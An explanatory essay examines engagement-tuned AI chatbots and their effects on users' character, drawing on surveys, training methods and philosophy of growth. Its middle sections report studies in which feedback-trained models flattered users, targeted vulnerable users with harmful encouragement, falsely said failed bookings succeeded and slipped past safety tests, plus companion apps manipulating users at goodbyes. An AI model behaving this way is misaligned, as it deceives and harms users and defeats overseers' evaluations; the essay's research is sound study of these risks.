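# AI conversation partners tuned for engagement, and what they do to human character and growth

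## AI systems as everyday conversation partners, and the argument about character

AI chatbots are programs that answer users in fluent, conversational language. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% of American adults use them. People bring them private troubles as well as practical tasks. Some writers worry about how this habit affects character, meaning a person's stable dispositions to notice, feel, judge and act in certain ways. They fear that companies will tune chatbots to keep people coming back, and that years of talking with them will leave users worse at thinking and at living with others, even if the chatbots' answers are all true.

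Suppose a user named Dana manages projects for a building firm. On Tuesday morning she pastes a budget that won't balance into a chatbot, and it finds a line she entered twice. That evening she tells it about a quarrel. An old friend cancelled on her for the third time, Dana sent a sharp message, and the friend has gone silent. Within seconds, the chatbot replies warmly that her frustration makes sense and drafts a message she could send. This may well be good advice, and one evening of it changes little about her. But if she does this for ten years, with most of her hard decisions and quarrels, will she be better or worse at telling when she was in the wrong, and will she still call her sister first?

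Dana's chatbot is a general assistant, like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, which companies sell mainly for getting things done. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai sell companionship, usually from a persona with a name and a temperament. Public debate often treats the two as the same, but far more people use assistants: 44% of American adults use ChatGPT and 3% use Character.ai, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Research on whole populations should therefore look at assistants first. The distinction is becoming less clear, according to *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of people who use Replika and ChatGPT.

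### How a chatbot gets its manner

To build an AI conversation partner, a company first trains a large neural network on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). The training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers billions of times to make its predictions a little better. After this training, the network can plausibly continue almost any piece of writing, but it has no consistent way of treating the person using it.

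Chatbots are trained on human preferences. The network produces two replies to the same message and a person marks the better one. Nobody could mark enough pairs to cover every conversation, so engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the marks. It scores each reply, and they adjust it until the replies people preferred tend to score higher. Then they train the chatbot to produce replies that score well. (Companies also use written guidelines and AI raters at this stage, which changes who does the marking more than it changes the method.) The scores reflect whatever the raters liked, for whatever reason. If raters liked correct answers but also liked hearing that they were right, the chatbot gives more of both. Rewarding the second produces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the case warrants.

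The company then runs product tests, giving different versions to different groups of users and keeping the one that does better. The company chooses the measure, which might be users' ratings or the share of people who come back the next week. So a chatbot can drift towards whatever keeps people talking, even if nobody at the company set out to make it flatter them.

### Where the worry comes from

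Many later critics start by asking what the technology does to us, as well as for us. The question comes from Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist who has studied people's attachments to computers since long before chatbots worked well. Her colleague Pat Pataranutaporn paraphrases it in *Echo Chambers of One*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode with him and Pattie Maes, two MIT researchers who study how people and AI systems affect each other. Pataranutaporn objects that people get what they want to hear when they may need to hear something else. Maes fears "bubbles of one", in which a person spirals into a private worldview echoed only by a sycophantic AI. She also thinks designers could instead build systems that sometimes disagree with users and help them grow.

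The Center for Humane Technology is an American non-profit that began as a critic of social media. Its essay *What's at Stake* (2026) traces the harms of chatbots to business models that put engagement and dependency ahead of users' wellbeing. The essay's most interesting claim is that disagreements with other people teach empathy and how to settle a conflict, and that someone who gets constant validation from a machine may start to find those disagreements a mere nuisance. The essay is advocacy, and it states as settled fact some effects that researchers are still trying to measure.

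In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his message for the Catholic Church's World Day of Social Communications, Pope Leo XIV (2026) warned against treating AI as an all-knowing "friend" or "oracle". He wrote that chatbots that are always present and excessively "affectionate" can become "hidden architects of our emotional states". Much of the message is about fakes, bias and error. It also argues that people lose abilities when they avoid the effort of thinking, and that people surrounded by reflections of themselves miss the chance to learn how to relate to others who are different. Those two points would apply even if chatbots never got a fact wrong.

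The wider public is uneasy too, mostly on other people's behalf. In a May 2026 poll reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 69% of American adults expected AI to weaken bonds between people. Yet when Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users about their own relationships, 72% said chatbots neither helped nor hurt them, and the rest split almost evenly. Users were more concerned about their own thinking, and 39% of those in Rainie and Anderson's poll felt they were growing too dependent on AI for answers. These surveys don't measure AI's actual effects. People are badly placed to notice slow changes in their own character, and forecasts about everyone else are easy to make.

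### The argument in six premises

These writers differ in what they emphasise, but an argument with six premises captures most of what they share.

1. AI systems will be a main interlocutor (a partner in conversation) for many people, on intellectual and emotional matters alike.
2. Companies will tune these systems for engagement, meaning measured use such as length of conversation and frequency of return. They will do so directly, or the market will do it for them by favouring the systems people return to most.
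3. What engages people departs from what helps them grow, where growth is lasting improvement in a person's capacities and character.
4. A main interlocutor shapes a person's character lastingly.
5. Users' choices will not correct this, because the influence changes what they choose.
6. At the scale of very many users, the resulting changes in character matter for the long-term future.

If all six claims hold, ordinary commercial development will leave a great many people with worse character than they could have had, the consequences will outlast those people, and consumer choice won't correct this.

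The claim about users' choices (premise 5) matters more than it may seem to, because it answers the obvious objection that Dana would drop a chatbot that was bad for her, as people drop a dull friend or a bad newspaper. If ten years with the chatbot have changed what Dana looks for in a conversation, her satisfaction is no longer good evidence that it has served her well. Without that answer, the argument is a familiar complaint about a product with faults, which competition can often fix.

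The full argument also needs all six premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give all six together only about a 26% chance (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). But the premises aren't really independent, since a world in which people talk to AI all day is also one in which companies compete hard for their time. And even without the claim about the long-term future, there is still a case for concern about the people who talk to AI.

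### Is AI becoming a main interlocutor?

Only premise 1 can be tested by simple counting, and even the counting is messier than headlines suggest, because every survey asks something different.

In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 American adults whether they ever use an AI chatbot. They found that 49% of adults do, 24% do so daily, and 16% do so several times a day or more. In August 2024, 33% told Pew they had *ever used* one. Because that question also counted people who had tried a chatbot and stopped, the true rise is probably a bit steeper than the two figures suggest. Rainie and Anderson found in May 2026 that 65% had used a large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) in the past week. This figure is higher even though the question was stricter, and three months of growth can't plausibly explain the gap. Differences in samples and wording are more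 likely explanations.

Pew Research Center asked chatbot users whether they had ever used chatbots for each of several purposes. Of these users, 20% (10% of all adults) said they had used them for emotional support or advice, and 8% (4% of all adults) for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) breaks the answers down by age and reports that 20% of all adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of those 65 and over.

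In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) classed 27% of internet-using American adults as "companion users", nearly three times Pew's figure. They screened about 4,000 people in May 2026, first for how often they used AI and then for emotional or social use of it. The label is a little misleading because most readers will think of companion apps, while the survey mainly describes people who confide in ChatGPT and its rivals. The category also includes people who ask for advice on important life issues or rehearse an awkward conversation, many of whom might answer no to a question about "emotional support". About a third of the group, or roughly 9% of adults online, consider their AI a friend, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026). Newsday reported that half said talking to AI makes them feel better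 when they are stressed or upset.

Wording affects the results just as much in other surveys. The American Psychological Association's annual stress survey, summarised in HealthDay's *More Americans Accepting Stress As An Unavoidable Part Of Daily Life* (2026), found that 49% of AI users had talked with a chatbot "as a friend" and 47% had used one in a role comparable to a mental health professional. Pew's figure for companionship was 8%, presumably because many people chat in a friendly way with a machine they would never go to for company. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study with results in between, in which nearly a third of adult users of generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health, as had almost half of the users in severe distress.

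So tens of millions of Americans talk to general assistants about personal matters. But the premise is that AI is a *main* conversation partner, and the evidence for that is thinner. In the stress survey, only one person in ten relied on AI for advice more than on friends and family. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that among 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, 34% had ever used a chatbot for mental health support and 27% had in the past month. PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026) puts the share who did so daily at only 3.6%. The recent users were also 50% more likely than the others to have gone to friends and 63% more likely to have gone to family, so AI looks more like an extra confidant than a replacement. Maes's *Echo Chambers of One* reports that when OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, analyzed real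 transcripts, only a very small share of users treated the chatbot almost as a lover or closest friend.

The most striking figure on the other side comes from a South Korean recruitment platform, which asked 1,110 Generation Z job seekers whom they turn to first with a worry. Kim (2026) reported for the news site iNews24 that 31% named friends, 26% generative AI and 18% family. Of the 70% who had confided in an AI, about three quarters had acted on its advice. Young job seekers don't represent Korea as a whole, let alone the world, and a recruitment firm's poll deserves some caution. Still, the poll includes the question needed to test the premise, which hardly any of the larger surveys include.

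The surveys also don't show much about whether people take intellectual and emotional talk to the same system, as Dana does. The closest evidence is a cross-tabulation by Rainie and Husser, in which 66% of people who use chatbots daily qualify as companion users, against 35% of those who use them a few times a month. Most heavy users, then, do talk to chatbots about their personal lives, but the table can't show whether the heavy use or the confiding came first.

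Premise 1 is a forecast as well as a description, and the trend supports it. In Pew's surveys, the share of American adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in mid-2023 to 44% in early 2026, though the wording changed slightly in 2026. Science News' *More young people are looking to AI chatbots for mental health help* reports that nearly one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 seek mental health advice from chatbots, and that most of them tell nobody. However, roughly seven in ten adult non-users told Pew they were unlikely to start within a year. Nobody knows yet whether young people will keep confiding in chatbots as they age or stop once their lives are more settled.

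On present evidence, a large minority of people talk to AI regularly, but it is the main conversation partner for a much smaller group, perhaps a tenth of adults at most when it comes to advice. Regular use may be enough for the argument about character, because a teacher or an older colleague can shape someone profoundly without being the person she talks to most. Even a tenth of American adults is more than 25 million people.

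## What it means to tune a conversation partner for engagement

Engagement is measured use of a product, including retention, the share of users still using it after a set time. Engagement optimisation means training, selecting or designing a system so that measured use rises, whatever the motive. A company that changes its chatbot to increase use is optimising for engagement, even if it believes that heavy use is a sign of happy users.

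It can do so by four routes.

1. Training on a usage signal. Engineers record what users did after each reply, such as whether they wrote back, and train the system to favour replies that keep people talking.
2. Training on momentary approval. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and engineers reward the kinds of reply that got a thumbs-up.
3. Choosing between versions by usage tests. When the company runs product tests, it keeps the version people use more.
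4. Interface design. The model stays as it is and the product around it changes, for example through notifications or suggested follow-up questions.

Training on approval is a borderline case, because a thumbs-up doesn't measure use. Strictly, it counts as tuning for engagement only when the company wants approval because approved replies bring people back. But approval has the same weakness as use. Dana presses thumbs-up seconds after reading the draft message to her friend, long before she could know whether sending it was wise.

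Usage tests can increase use even when the training doesn't reward engagement. A company might train a chatbot purely for accuracy, end up with ten equally accurate versions, and release the one whose test group came back most often.

### Being engaging and maximising engagement

A good teacher is engaging too, and her pupils look forward to her lessons, but unlike an engagement optimiser, she puts their learning ahead of their attention. When a pupil would rather hear another story than try a hard exercise, she sets the exercise, and she is pleased when he no longer needs her. If the school paid teachers by the hour of attention and sacked those who held less of it, the teachers who remained would tell more stories and set fewer hard exercises.

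A small increase in the chance that a user returns can lead to much more use. Suppose, for illustration, that a user comes back for another session with probability 0.8 if the chatbot validates her and 0.7 if it challenges her, and that this probability, p, stays the same after every session. The expected number of sessions, counting the first, is 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1−p). That makes 5 sessions with validation and about 3.3 with challenge, or 50% more use with validation.

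A company that compares the two versions by how much people use them will pick validation. The calculation leaves out the user's friendships and judgement, so the company would make the same choice whether validation did her good or harm. If challenging replies brought people back with probability 0.85, they would yield 6.7 sessions and the company would pick challenge instead. Optimising for engagement takes no account of growth, and it does damage only where the two conflict. Premise 3 (that what engages people departs from what helps them grow) addresses how often they conflict.

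### Chai Research's experiment

Companies rarely publish how they tune chatbots for engagement. An early exception is Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's method in full.

They started with GPT-J, an open language model that was already small for its time, and trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. Next they needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies. Paying people to mark them would have been slow, so they let users' behaviour do the marking. If a user kept writing, the replies so far counted as engaging, and the last one or two before she left counted as failures. A reply also counted as a failure if the user pressed the button that asks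 for a different one. (They tried star ratings as well, with weaker results.)

They trained a reward model on these automatic labels to predict whether a reply would count as engaging. They did not change the chatbot's own network. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies, the reward model scored them, and the app showed only the highest-scoring one. To measure retention in live tests, the team put new users into groups of at least 10,000, kept each group on one system for thirty days, and compared these groups with one that had no reward model.

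| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The replies that keep a user typing differ somewhat from those that bring the user back a month later. Tuning based on predictions of whether the user would keep writing produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention.

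The paper's abstract gives conversations "up to 70%" longer, but the largest increase in the body is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different underlying chatbot. The gain in retention is relative, and the paper gives no base rate. If 10% of the comparison group had still been around after a month, 13% of the best group would have been. The team also left conversations of more than 100 messages out of its averages because a few enormous ones made the average unstable. This was statistically sound, but it means the measure of length omits the people one would most want to know about. About 1.2% of conversations ran past 500 messages, and 0.1% ran past 5,000.

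Even with those caveats, the method worked, and it took little computing power. The reward model had 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers), tiny even by the standards of the time. Training it on ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making it ten times as large added about 5. A company with many users therefore has an advantage in tuning for engagement, because it has more conversations to train on, and better tuning brings it more users. Irvine and colleagues planned to exploit this by retraining the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations.

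They reasonably assumed that people who enjoy a conversation stay longer, and then tried to increase how long users stayed without ever asking whether the users were better off.

### Training on the thumbs-up

No company has published an equally full account of training on approval, but researchers have simulated it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues began with a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played its users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, then repeated the process with new conversations.

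The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble, and it appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement. When a flight booking failed, it told the user that the booking had gone through, because the user couldn't see the error and rated bad news poorly. It also played down the risks to users who were undecided about doing something harmful, and agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

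The most worrying result came when the researchers cut the share of therapy users who rewarded bad advice to 2%. Training produced a chatbot that picked out those users by cues in what it was told about them, gave them harmful encouragement, and treated everyone else properly. A company looking at averages would see a well-behaved product. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language hardly registered the change.

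The obvious fixes worked less well than hoped. Even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data, they barely reduced the harm, though they did improve scores on safety tests. Using a second model to screen out bad conversations worked better, except in the booking setting, where the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking people out of the trip, for example by bringing up the weather in New York.

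The users in the study were all simulated, and the researchers wrote the rules by which these users rewarded bad replies. The researchers concede that the setting with undecided users was unrealistic. The study therefore doesn't measure how often real training goes wrong this way. It does show that if a small group of users rewards bad advice, training will produce a model that finds and exploits them. It would be surprising if no such group existed among hundreds of millions of users.

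A real case followed five months later. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and within days it was withdrawing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the responses, and the balance between them affects how the model behaves. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, such as better use of memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said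 it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The usage test also failed to catch the sycophancy. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, and their clicks, patterns of use and preferences in side-by-side comparisons showed that they liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt something was slightly off, but none of the launch checks measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the version because the user data was good. It later called this decision "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when test results are good.

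This is a company's account of its own mistake, and since several changes went out together, outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The quick withdrawal suggests that OpenAI didn't want a flattering model, but premise 2 doesn't depend on its intent. Ordinary tuning produced the model, and it passed an ordinary test. OpenAI caught the problem over a weekend because the change was large and sudden. A change a tenth the size, repeated in every update because users liked each new version slightly better, would probably have gone unnoticed.

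### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps have more reason than assistants to keep people talking, and the end of a conversation is a good place to look for attempts to do so. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye with a stock line, such as one saying it was logging off. They collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app, and two people classified them.

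On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used some emotional tactic to hold the user back. Companions protested that the user was leaving too soon, claimed to exist only for her, or hinted at something they still had to tell her. Some, in the manner of role-play, described grabbing her by the arm. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, and it produced no such replies. (Including it brings the average down to 31%. And although the paper's abstract calls the farewells "real", no human user sent them.)

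De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work on people. They had 1,161 adults chat for fifteen minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies. People sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds when it simply said goodbye, compared with 3.6 messages and 98 seconds when it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left. The paper's headline figure, engagement up to 14 times higher, is accurate enough but makes a 98-second stay sound longer than it is.

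In a second experiment, participants who got the teasing reply were much more curious than those who got the plain one but expected no more fun from continuing, so enjoyment does not explain why people stayed. In the first experiment, the researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back after one of the manipulative replies. These messages raised measured use, but three quarters of the people were repeating that they were leaving, many of them politely, offering the machine reassurance or a time to talk later.

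Customers would punish some of these replies. When a further 1,137 people read such exchanges on an imaginary app, possessive and needy replies raised their stated intention to quit it from 46 to about 70 or more on a 100-point scale. The teasing reply, which had kept people in the chat longest, left that intention at 43, no different from a plain goodbye. People do have some defence, because those who sense an intent to manipulate feel less of the curiosity that keeps others in the chat, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the research from the HBS AI Institute.

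The audit tested single goodbyes to unfamiliar chatbots, so its results may not apply to relationships that have lasted years. It also doesn't show why the chatbots replied as they did. Someone may have instructed them to keep users talking, training on usage data may have favoured clingy replies, or the chatbots may simply be imitating melodrama in the fiction they were trained on. Chai, the only one of the five companies known to have trained a reward model on usage data, had the lowest rate of such replies, so a companion's goodbye may not be a reliable measure of how hard its maker tunes for engagement.

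### Why use is a poor guide to what users want

Some people keep chatting while insisting that they have to leave. Even a company with the best intentions will conclude that they want to stay if it can only observe their behavior. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this problem mathematically, with social media feeds in mind. It assumes that the platform aims only to make its users happy.

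They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or she may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could reasonably have inferred that she wanted more.

In the model, each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is in front of her, and a reflective self, which thinks about whether the time is well spent. Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective self's preferences as what she actually wants. She goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos. Each item is worth v to the reflective self while her interest lasts, and spending time on it means giving up W, the value of what she would otherwise be doing. After each item, she is still interested with probability q. With probability m, called moreishness, an item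 hooks the impulsive self, and she goes on to the next one without deciding anything. When her interest has run out, she can leave only once an item fails to hook her.

Her visit therefore has two parts, one in which she gets something out of it and one in which she is merely stuck. The expected number of items is

1/(1−q) + m/(1−m)

and the expected benefit to her reflective self is

(v−W)/(1−q) − mW/(1−m).

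The stuck part enters the first formula with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign.

As an invented example, let v be 1.5, W be 1 and q be 0.8, and suppose at first that nothing is moreish. She looks at 5 items and gains 2.5. The platform then tries two changes separately. One makes the content better, so that her interest lasts longer (q rises to 6/7), and she looks at 7 items and gains 3.5. The other makes the content more moreish (m rises to 2/3) without changing its quality, and she again looks at 7 items but gains only 0.5. The platform's figures for session length show the same improvement in both cases.

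If the platform keeps raising moreishness, her use climbs slightly, to 7.5 items, at which point the visit is worth nothing to her. If moreishness rises any further, she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who announce they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users. The company sees engagement rise steadily and then collapse, but doesn't know why.

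They don't conclude that everything moreish is bad, because the more gripping version of something is often also more enjoyable. In those cases, use and benefit rise together for a while before they diverge. They advise platforms to use evidence other than time spent to find out which kind of content they have. Even a little extra information about users can help.

The comparison with Dana holds up well, even though a chatbot's replies aren't items in a feed. She may still be discussing her friend's silence with the chatbot at eleven at night because the conversation is helping her see it differently, or because each sympathetic reply invites one more message, and a log of the session would look much the same in either case.

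The model makes companies look better than it should in one respect, because it holds the reflective self fixed. Dana always knows, on a calm morning, what her evenings with the chatbot are worth, and she gives them up when they do her more harm than good. Under Premise 5 (that the influence changes what users choose), she can't count on this.

### Do companies in fact tune for engagement?

Premise 2 is that companies will tune AI systems for engagement, or that the market will do it for them. OpenAI has publicly denied one version of this. It wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also introduced break reminders for long sessions. In January 2026, when announcing that it would test advertising, it repeated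 the pledge in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026): "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

Both statements are about time. The earlier one adds that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that the product is useful. But returning is also a form of engagement, and it can rise much more than conversation length does. Chai's reward model that predicted whether users would ask for a different reply raised retention by a quarter while lengthening conversations by less than 4%. A company could therefore keep its promise about time and still tune heavily for return visits.

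OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update lists patterns of use among the things it looks at before releasing a version. Watching a number is different from optimising it, and OpenAI hasn't said that it trains its models on whether users return. OpenAI names the kinds of signal it trains on but not their weights, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

A column published by Advisor Perspectives (2026) expected OpenAI to keep its other promises about advertising for a while, but judged the one about time spent harder to keep. This is a commentator's forecast without inside evidence, though the company's record gives it some support. The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called advertising a "last resort" and found its combination with AI "uniquely unsettling". He was presumably sincere, but his company then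 needed the money.

ChatGPT's first ads appeared in February 2026. By the end of August, they were bringing in $1 billion a year at an annualized rate, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In early December, OpenAI's finance chief put the rate at $3 billion, as reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). She was speaking just after Cyber Monday, which inflates any such figure, and the rate before the holidays had been $2 billion. Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) reports that the ads run in 89 countries, on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan but not on the more expensive ones.

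How strongly advertising encourages a company to tune for engagement depends on what advertisers pay for. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, they can pay each time someone sees an ad or each time someone clicks on one. Payment by view rewards longer conversations, since every further answer is another place to put an ad. But Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) reports that most campaigns now pay for clicks or for results such as purchases. Those advertisers want to reach people who are about to buy something, so an hour-long conversation about a quarrel is of no use to them.

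OpenAI also said at the outset that it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects, including mental health, so Dana's conversation about her friend may earn the company nothing directly. It could still earn money indirectly, because a person who brings her troubles to ChatGPT is likely to shop there too. Ads may also become less separate from conversation. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes the company as exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people inside ChatGPT.

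Subscriptions give the company a different incentive, which is to get users to renew. Someone on a flat monthly fee brings in no more money by talking for an extra hour, and the computing costs the company money. OpenAI argues that subscriptions align its goals with its users', since people keep paying for what helps them. That is partly right, but people also keep paying for things that comfort them, and the company can't tell from a renewal alone which reason a user had.

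Companion apps' revenue is tied more closely to use. De Freitas and colleagues note that these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which grow when people stay. In 2022, Chai limited users who didn't pay to 70 messages a day. Users who hit the limit and couldn't bear to stop had the strongest reason to subscribe.

Usefulness pays best at work. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to companies, and its *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes finance teams modelling scenarios and engineers reasoning through code. OpenAI also charges software developers by the amount they use, but they can compare the bill with the results. If the chatbot misses the line that Dana entered twice, the budget still won't balance, and her firm has a reason to try a rival. Nothing comparable happens when it takes her side too readily against her friend. So even a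 company that earns most of its money from useful work is under little pressure to be useful in the evening conversation, where users' approval may be its main remaining guide.

The goodbye experiments also make the market half of the premise plausible, since the most effective tactic didn't reduce goodwill toward the imaginary app. Flourish shows that companies with other aims can still offer something different.

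Premise 2 is well supported for companion apps, because one company published its method and the others have similar incentives. For general assistants, which far more people use, the evidence supports only a weaker version of the premise. Their makers train them partly on approval and choose versions partly by how much people use them, while also considering accuracy and safety. They also have stronger business reasons to bring people back than to keep them talking. The argument about character still works with this weaker version if the replies that bring people back are often worse for them than the replies they would otherwise have got.

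## What human growth is, and what conversation partners contribute to it

A critic who calls one reply worse for Dana than another needs some standard besides whether she comes back. The argument about character uses growth as that standard. A change counts as growth only if it lasts, is for the better, and takes place in the person's own capacities or character, not only in her circumstances or tools.

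Because chatbots improve so much of what people produce, it is easy to mistake better work for personal growth. If Dana's messages become more tactful because a chatbot drafts them, her messages have improved. She has grown only if she is also more tactful face to face, with no time to consult anything. For many skills, it is fair to judge people with their tools. Nobody thinks less of a man who needs glasses to see, and few people regret using a calculator instead of doing long division. But Dana has to be sorry herself when she apologizes, even if a chatbot writes the apology.

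### What growth is easily confused with

Lasting change is not enough for growth. A man whose business partner robs him may be warier for the rest of his life. He has grown if that wariness makes him read contracts properly, but not if it leaves him unable to trust his wife.

Pleasure, getting what one wants and mental health are harder to separate from growth, but an invented case helps. Martin used to play the cello in an amateur quartet, but he found practising a chore and gave it up. He now spends his evenings talking about music with a chatbot. He sleeps well, has no symptoms of any disorder, and has everything he wants. But he has attempted nothing difficult for three years, and when his daughter asks for help with something hard, he finds a reason to put it off. Giving up the cello was not a failing in itself, since people are entitled to rest. But he should still be able to take on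 something hard if his life requires it, and it looks doubtful that he could.

Ruth's husband died last winter. She cries most days, wants only to have him back, and would worry any doctor who gave her a depression questionnaire. She has also learned to do the accounts he always did, to talk about him with her children without leaving the room, and to let a neighbour see her in a bad state. She is growing even though she is miserable. A chatbot that cheered her up each evening by writing in her husband's voice would improve her score on a mood scale more than one that left her sad and suggested she ring the neighbour, but it might also keep her from growing any further.

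Suffering doesn't necessarily improve people. Grief often just wears them down, and someone who is severely depressed may need relief before she can learn anything. Mental health often makes growth possible, and enjoyment keeps people practising. But people can feel better without growing, so a study that measures only how chatbot users feel can't show whether they are growing.

### Accounts of how people grow

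In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separates intellectual virtue, which comes mostly from teaching, from moral virtue, which comes from habit. People have eyesight before they use it, but they acquire virtues as they acquire crafts, by practising. They become just by acting justly and brave by acting bravely. Practice can also make people worse, just as playing the lyre badly makes bad lyre players. So Dana is practising something every evening, and if she spends ten years describing quarrels from her own side to a listener who agrees, she will become very good at it.

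John Stuart Mill took his ideal of human growth from Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian scholar and statesman. Humboldt held that a human being's proper end is the fullest and most harmonious development of his powers, which requires freedom and a variety of situations. In chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill uses this ideal to argue against following custom for its own sake. The experience behind a custom may be too narrow, or people may have misread it, or they may have read it correctly but it doesn't suit a particular person. Even if the custom is good and suits him, someone who follows it merely because it is the custom makes no choice. He therefore gets no practice in the faculties that choosing requires, which for Mill include observation, judgement, discrimination, firmness and self-control.

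Mill's argument also applies to advice from a machine. A good enough chatbot could give Dana sound advice that suits her, but she would get no practice in choosing if she simply followed it. Mill writes that "the mental and moral, like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used." He imagines human-shaped machines that build houses, fight battles and say prayers, and thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for them. He accepts advice, and expects the young to learn what experience has established and adults to interpret it for themselves. But he thinks adopting a conclusion without seeing the grounds for it weakens a person's reason.

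In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do things, from second-order desires, which are desires to have certain desires. A person's will is the desire that moves her to act. A second-order volition, as Sider puts it in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, is "a wanting that something be your will". An unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want that desire to move him to act. Frankfurt's "wanton" doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act.

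Frankfurt's scheme suggests that people grow as the desires they act on become the ones they want to act on, though he didn't present it as a theory of growth. If Dana wishes she weren't someone who sends sharp messages, she grows by sending fewer. But the scheme doesn't limit what people may want, so it gives no grounds for criticizing Martin if he wholeheartedly wants his quiet evenings.

It also has little to offer someone who doesn't yet know what to want. In an interview excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), Callard asks how people get themselves to care about things they don't yet care about. Her example is a student who takes a class in order to appreciate classical music. The music's full value can hardly be the student's reason for going, because if she already saw it, she wouldn't need the class.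 In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that the student acts on a provisional kind of reason. She sees enough to know that her appreciation is defective and needs to improve.

Callard calls this process aspiration and contrasts it with ambition, which serves values a person already has. A student who takes the music class only for the grade isn't aspiring. Callard also holds that nobody can aspire to what isn't good. Rosen (2019), in *Matt Rosen ’20 reviews a recent book through a philosophical lens*, gives the example of a would-be gangster, who can have the ambition to become one and even train for it, but can't aspire to it.

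If Callard is right, any product that learns from users' ratings serves aspirants badly. A thumbs-up records what a person values now, and an aspirant thinks her present tastes aren't good enough. In her first month of listening to string quartets, she will probably be bored and give them low ratings, and a system trained on those ratings will offer her something else. She needs people who already appreciate what she is trying to appreciate. "Aspirants are characteristically needy people," Callard writes in a passage quoted in DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self*, and she includes parents, teachers and coaches among the people they need.

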